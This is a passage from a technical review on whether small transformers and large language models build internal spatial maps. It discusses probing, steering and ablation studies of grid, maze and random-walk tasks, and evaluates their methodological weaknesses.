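|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering routes | large taxi models | distinct rides, repeated passes, starting points | one each |
| Demands of the next step | grid walkers | none intended | one for each of 12 designs per version |
| Next-latent prediction, streets | small taxi models | none intended | one with, two without |
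| Next-latent prediction, path-stars | path-star models | none intended | five each |
| Network size | random-walk taxi models | amount of training, batch size | one large, two small |
| Stage of training | small taxi model | none | one |
| Readable map | maze models | data, size, tokens that count in training | one each |

Chance can change which algorithm a model learns, as it did in the permutation-tracking models, so the number of training runs matters. The effect of the taxi training data is probably too large to be due to chance, since all four random-walk models reliably encode at least 99.6% of intersections and both shortest-path models encode fewer than 20%. There is no similar evidence to rule out chance for the order in which the taxi model's abilities appeared, or for the idea that position encoding determines how a maze model stores its connections.

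## Do the findings carry over to large language models?

The models described so far were trained only on grids, mazes, graphs or taxi rides. Large language models are trained on general text, and spatial problems are a small part of it. Researchers have found spatial information inside several of these models and have changed some answers by editing that information. However, none of the studies below identifies the algorithm a large model uses to choose a route.

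### Places in the weights and places in the prompt

Rome is in the same place in every text that mentions it, so training can store its location in the weights, as with the taxi model's intersections. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to look inside language models for the latitude and longitude of real places. A model can pick up this kind of geography from statistics on which words occur together. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Tehenan, Moya and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered geographical structure this way, including the layout of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*.

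Unlike Rome, a cup has no fixed location, so a model that reads "The cup is above the table" has to build the layout from the prompt, as the grid and maze models do. Finding Rome's location with a probe doesn't show whether the model can do this. The studies below all test layouts described in the prompt.

### Above, below, left and right

Tehenan and colleagues gave a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model short descriptions of 61 objects in six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly from the activation just before the full stop. But each description names the relation, so a probe could succeed by detecting a word such as "above", even if the model doesn't represent the layout.

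The arrangement of the relations is more informative. If the model arranges them like directions in space, "below" should point the opposite way from "above", and "diagonally above and right" should lie close to the sum of its two parts. The table gives the angle between the expected and actual directions at layer 24, where 0° is perfect and unrelated directions are about 90° apart:

| Comparison | Full activation space | After PCA |
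|---|---|---|
| Above and the reverse of below | 63° | 12° |
| Left and the reverse of right | 15° | 5° |
| In front and the reverse of behind | 84° | 6° |
| Diagonal relations and the sums of their parts, average of four | 67° | 6° |

In the full space, only left and right are close to being opposites. The neat axes appear after the vectors are reduced to a few principal components. PCA removes whatever the vectors have in common, so the axes may be real but only part of what the vectors encode. The diagonal result also has a simpler explanation. The phrase "diagonally above and right" contains both "above" and "right", so its activation could resemble a mixture of the two even if the model doesn't represent geometry.

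To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers added one of them to the residual stream just before the answer and asked where the object was. Over 100 trials per relation, the answer matched the added direction every time for above, below and left, 79% of the time for right, 62% for in front and 5% for behind. They suspect that phrases of several tokens, such as "in front of", are harder to steer, but that can't explain why "behind", a single word, did worst.

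A more serious problem is that the test asks the model to name the direction the researchers just added, so the edit could raise the logit of "above" without changing the model's representation of where the object is. A better test would ask a question whose correct answer differs from the added direction. For example, if the edit puts the cup below the table, the model should answer that the table is above the cup.

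### One grid in six formats

In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) asked Llama 3 models with 1 to 90 billion parameters to move an agent to a goal on an empty 5×5 grid. He described the same grid in six formats: two with explicit coordinates, two that drew the grid in symbols or words, and two in prose. Every prompt gave the agent's current position, so the models didn't need path integration. Because the grid also had no walls, comparing the agent's coordinates with the goal's was enough to choose a good move.

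The largest model reached the goal in 98% of trials when the coordinates were in JSON, and the two largest models each succeeded in more than 74% of trials in every format. The 8-billion-parameter model depended much more on the format. It succeeded in 66% of trials with JSON but only 30% with the best format that didn't give coordinates. A random walker succeeded in about 10%.

Martorell then probed the 8-billion-parameter model. Linear probes recovered the positions of the agent and the goal in every format, but a probe fitted to one format mostly failed on the others. The model therefore seems to encode the same position differently depending on how the prompt describes it. Some units, however, responded similarly in all six formats. Of these, 448 correlated with the agent's horizontal coordinate, 258 with its vertical coordinate and 286 with whether the chosen move was correct. No unit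 picked out a single cell in every format.

Silencing the 286 units barely affected navigation. With JSON prompts, the success rate was 55%, compared with 59% for the intact model and 62% with the position units silenced. If each condition had 100 trials, as in the main experiment, differences this small could easily be due to chance. When Martorell instead silenced every unit that correlated with correct moves in the JSON format, which was 59.7% of all units, the model stopped producing coherent actions.

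One ablation therefore removed too little to matter, and the other damaged the model too much to be informative. Editing a direction, as the taxi model's teleportation test did, would avoid this problem. Researchers could move the agent's encoded position from one side of the goal to the other and check whether the model turns the agent round.

### Position without heading

The clearest evidence that a pretrained model uses an encoded position comes from An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*. They gave models with seven and eight billion parameters multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Arabic, and the models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. The English results for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model were:

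| Task | Accuracy | Best probe R² |
|---|---|---|
| Combine relations such as "A is left of B" | 49% | 0.37 |
| Track which way one is facing after several turns | 28% | about 0 |
| Follow movement commands to a final position | 62% | 0.40 |

The paper's text gives a lower R² for the last task, about 0.25. Either value is far below what Baumgartner's probes reached in the random-walk model, but the tasks are too different to compare closely.

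When the researchers patched layers 14 to 18 with activations from a different position, the model's answers shifted towards that position. Removing the most important spatial SAE features lowered accuracy on movement commands by 14.5%, while removing unrelated features made almost no difference. This difference is good evidence that the spatial features contribute to the answers.

The same ablation lowered accuracy by 29% on the heading task, but that result is hard to interpret because the model was already close to chance and the probes found no heading information that the features could encode. The model's poor performance is consistent with results on *SpatialText* (2026), a text-only benchmark on which language models do well with compass directions but poorly with left and right or clock-face directions.

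The Llama model in the same study got 2% to 4% of the English questions right, far worse than guessing, so it probably often failed to answer in the required form. But probes read positions from its activations about as well as from Qwen's (R² of 0.38 and 0.39). So a model can score close to zero even when its activations contain useful spatial information.

The features for the three tasks overlapped by only 12% to 18%, which makes a single shared map unlikely. This is better evidence of fragmentation than the probes' accuracy, which peaks in the middle layers and then falls sharply. An and colleagues describe the representations as transient because of that pattern, but a model that navigates well can also lose its layout in the last layers, as the random-walk model of Baumgartner and colleagues does.

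### Layouts that a model forms but hardly uses

A random walk can also give a language model a map that it couldn't have learned in training. Each place on a grid gets an ordinary, unrelated word, and the prompt lists the words in the order a walker visits them, without compass moves. As the walk gets longer, the model's vectors for neighbouring words become more alike. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, measure this with normalised Dirichlet energy:

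E = Σ_neighbours ‖h_i − h_j‖² / Σ_all pairs ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average activation for word i. A lower value means the vectors follow the grid more closely. In three Gemma 3 models and one OLMo 2 model, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the vectors generally came to reflect the grid.

The models had trouble using the grid structure in their vectors. They reliably continued a walk on the grid when it was in their own unfinished reply. When the same walk was in the user's message and the models had to start a new reply, they often chose a word that wasn't a neighbour on the grid, although the vectors followed the grid equally well in both cases.

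The second test followed the walk with example pairs of words two steps apart in one direction, then asked for the partner of a new word. On the 4×4 grid, the models were right about 40% of the time, but this overstates how well they used the map. The grid has only eight such pairs, and each word belongs to exactly one. The six example pairs used 12 of the 16 words, and the question used another. A model that guessed among the remaining three would be right a third of the time.

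When Lepori and colleagues instead listed each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models scored above 75%, so these models could often infer the rule when they had a usable layout. In the original task, the words' vectors followed the grid less closely in the example pairs than in the walk, so the layout apparently didn't carry over to the pairs, where the model needed it.

The grid in the activations could also appear without any component computing positions. Each word in a walk follows one of its neighbours, so if attention mixes a little of the previous word into the current one, neighbouring words will have similar average vectors, which could produce the grid.

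GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did better when the places lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models scored almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates, so they too could apply the rule once they had a map.

### Worked examples help

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) improved performance without any training by putting up to 32 complete worked examples in the prompt before the question. Each example had its own walk and a new assignment of words to places. Accuracy rose on five kinds of graph in all three Qwen3 models they studied most closely, and the gains levelled off as they added examples. Lepori and colleagues had tried adding worked examples without success, but they used at most three,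 all with the same words in the same places.

Probes identified which words were neighbours about equally well with 0 worked examples and with 32, so the examples didn't make the layout clearer. They did change where the model encoded it, since probes fitted on prompts with many examples failed on activations from prompts with none.

To test whether the models used the layout, the researchers erased the subspace containing it at every layer. They refitted the probe and repeated the erasure up to 20 times, because the network can rebuild information from what remains. Erasing the layout lowered the probability of the correct answer more than erasing random subspaces of the same size did, especially when the prompt included worked examples.

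Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement comes from shortcuts, such as eliminating words that the prompt has already used. Worked examples could easily teach that shortcut. But elimination doesn't require a layout, so it doesn't explain why erasing the layout did more harm when the prompt included examples. The models therefore seem to use the layout more when they have examples, though still only partly. The study doesn't trace how a model uses the layout to find the word two steps away.

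### Mazes as lists and as drawings

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, tested four commercial models on mazes, with 50 mazes of each size. They presented each maze either as a list of connections, much like the prompts for Stan and Terry, or as a drawing made of text characters. These are the percentages of correct paths when the prompt told the model to reason step by step first:

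| Model | 5×5 list | 5×5 drawing | 7×7 list | 7×7 drawing | 9×9 list | 9×9 drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86 | 34 | 80 | 16 | 42 | 14 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78 | 26 | 60 | 8 | 24 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74 | 30 | 40 | 14 | 24 | 10 |

Three of the four did much better with lists. Li and colleagues conclude that language models don't develop robust spatial world models, because a model with an abstract map should handle either format.

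All four are small or older models by the standards of October 2026, so the scores don't show what the strongest current models can do. The scoring was also strict. A path counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference solution, even though the mazes contain loops and often have several valid routes.

Some of the differences between prompts look more like artefacts than differences in spatial ability. With a plain prompt, Claude solved none of the 5×5 lists, 28% of the 6×6 lists and none of the 7×7 lists. When the prompt asked for an explanation after the path, it solved 74% of the 5×5 lists, although an explanation written after the path can't help the model find it. The model may have reasoned first anyway, or the longer prompt may have made the required answer clearer.

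The drawings may be harder for reasons unrelated to the model's internal map. Vertically adjacent cells can be many tokens apart in the text, so the model has to reconstruct the columns before it can find a route. A model that fails at that step might still be able to represent a maze once it had read one. A model can also have an accurate map and still produce bad routes, as the taxi model did. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural and that the models may encode spatial structure they don't use consistently.

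Success with lists isn't evidence of a map either. When asked which of two cells was closer to a third, Gemini often wrote out a breadth-first search, which visits all cells one step away, then those two steps away, and so on. It can do this by looking up connections in the list, without knowing where the cells are.

The researchers also repeated a distance question later in the same prompt to see whether the models would reuse their earlier work. Gemini and GPT-5-mini recalculated the answer, while Claude sometimes referred to its previous analysis. Recalculating is weak evidence that a model lacks a map, because a model with a map might still check its answer.

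### What blocks a full circuit

The small-model studies depended on control over the training data, but outsiders largely don't know what data a commercial model was trained on. The model is unlikely to have seen a newly generated maze, but it will have seen many explanations of how to solve mazes and programs that solve them. Researchers also can't retrain a large model on several versions of its data to find out which texts gave it a spatial representation.

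A more practical problem is that a street name in a large model may take up several tokens, and the model may not identify the street until the last one. In the maze models each cell is one token, so researchers know where to read and patch it. Tehenan and colleagues and Matsutani and colleagues average the activations over an object's tokens, which works for a probe but hides which token later layers use. Patching is harder still, because replacing a name with one of a different length shifts every later token in the prompt. Lepori and colleagues avoided the problem by using only one-token words, but this makes the prompts less like real directions.

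Written reasoning moves much of the computation out of a single forward pass. Once a model has written "now at row 2, column 3", it can read its position from the text instead of keeping it in the residual stream. A circuit for the next token would then explain only one step of a search. A full explanation would also have to show that the model relies on what it wrote, for example by changing the written position halfway through and checking whether the next move fits the change. Lepori and colleagues say they don't understand how written reasoning helps models get past the limits of their internal representations. When they removed the reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently did worse, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did substantially better. They couldn't study the activations of either model because outside researchers don't have access to them.

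Even a complete circuit might apply to only one kind of prompt. Martorell's probes rarely transferred between formats, and An and colleagues found that the most important features differed between English, Chinese and Arabic. The word-grid task in the smallest Qwen3 model would be a good place to start. The model's weights are public, a short program can generate matched pairs of walks, and worked examples make the model more likely to use the layout.
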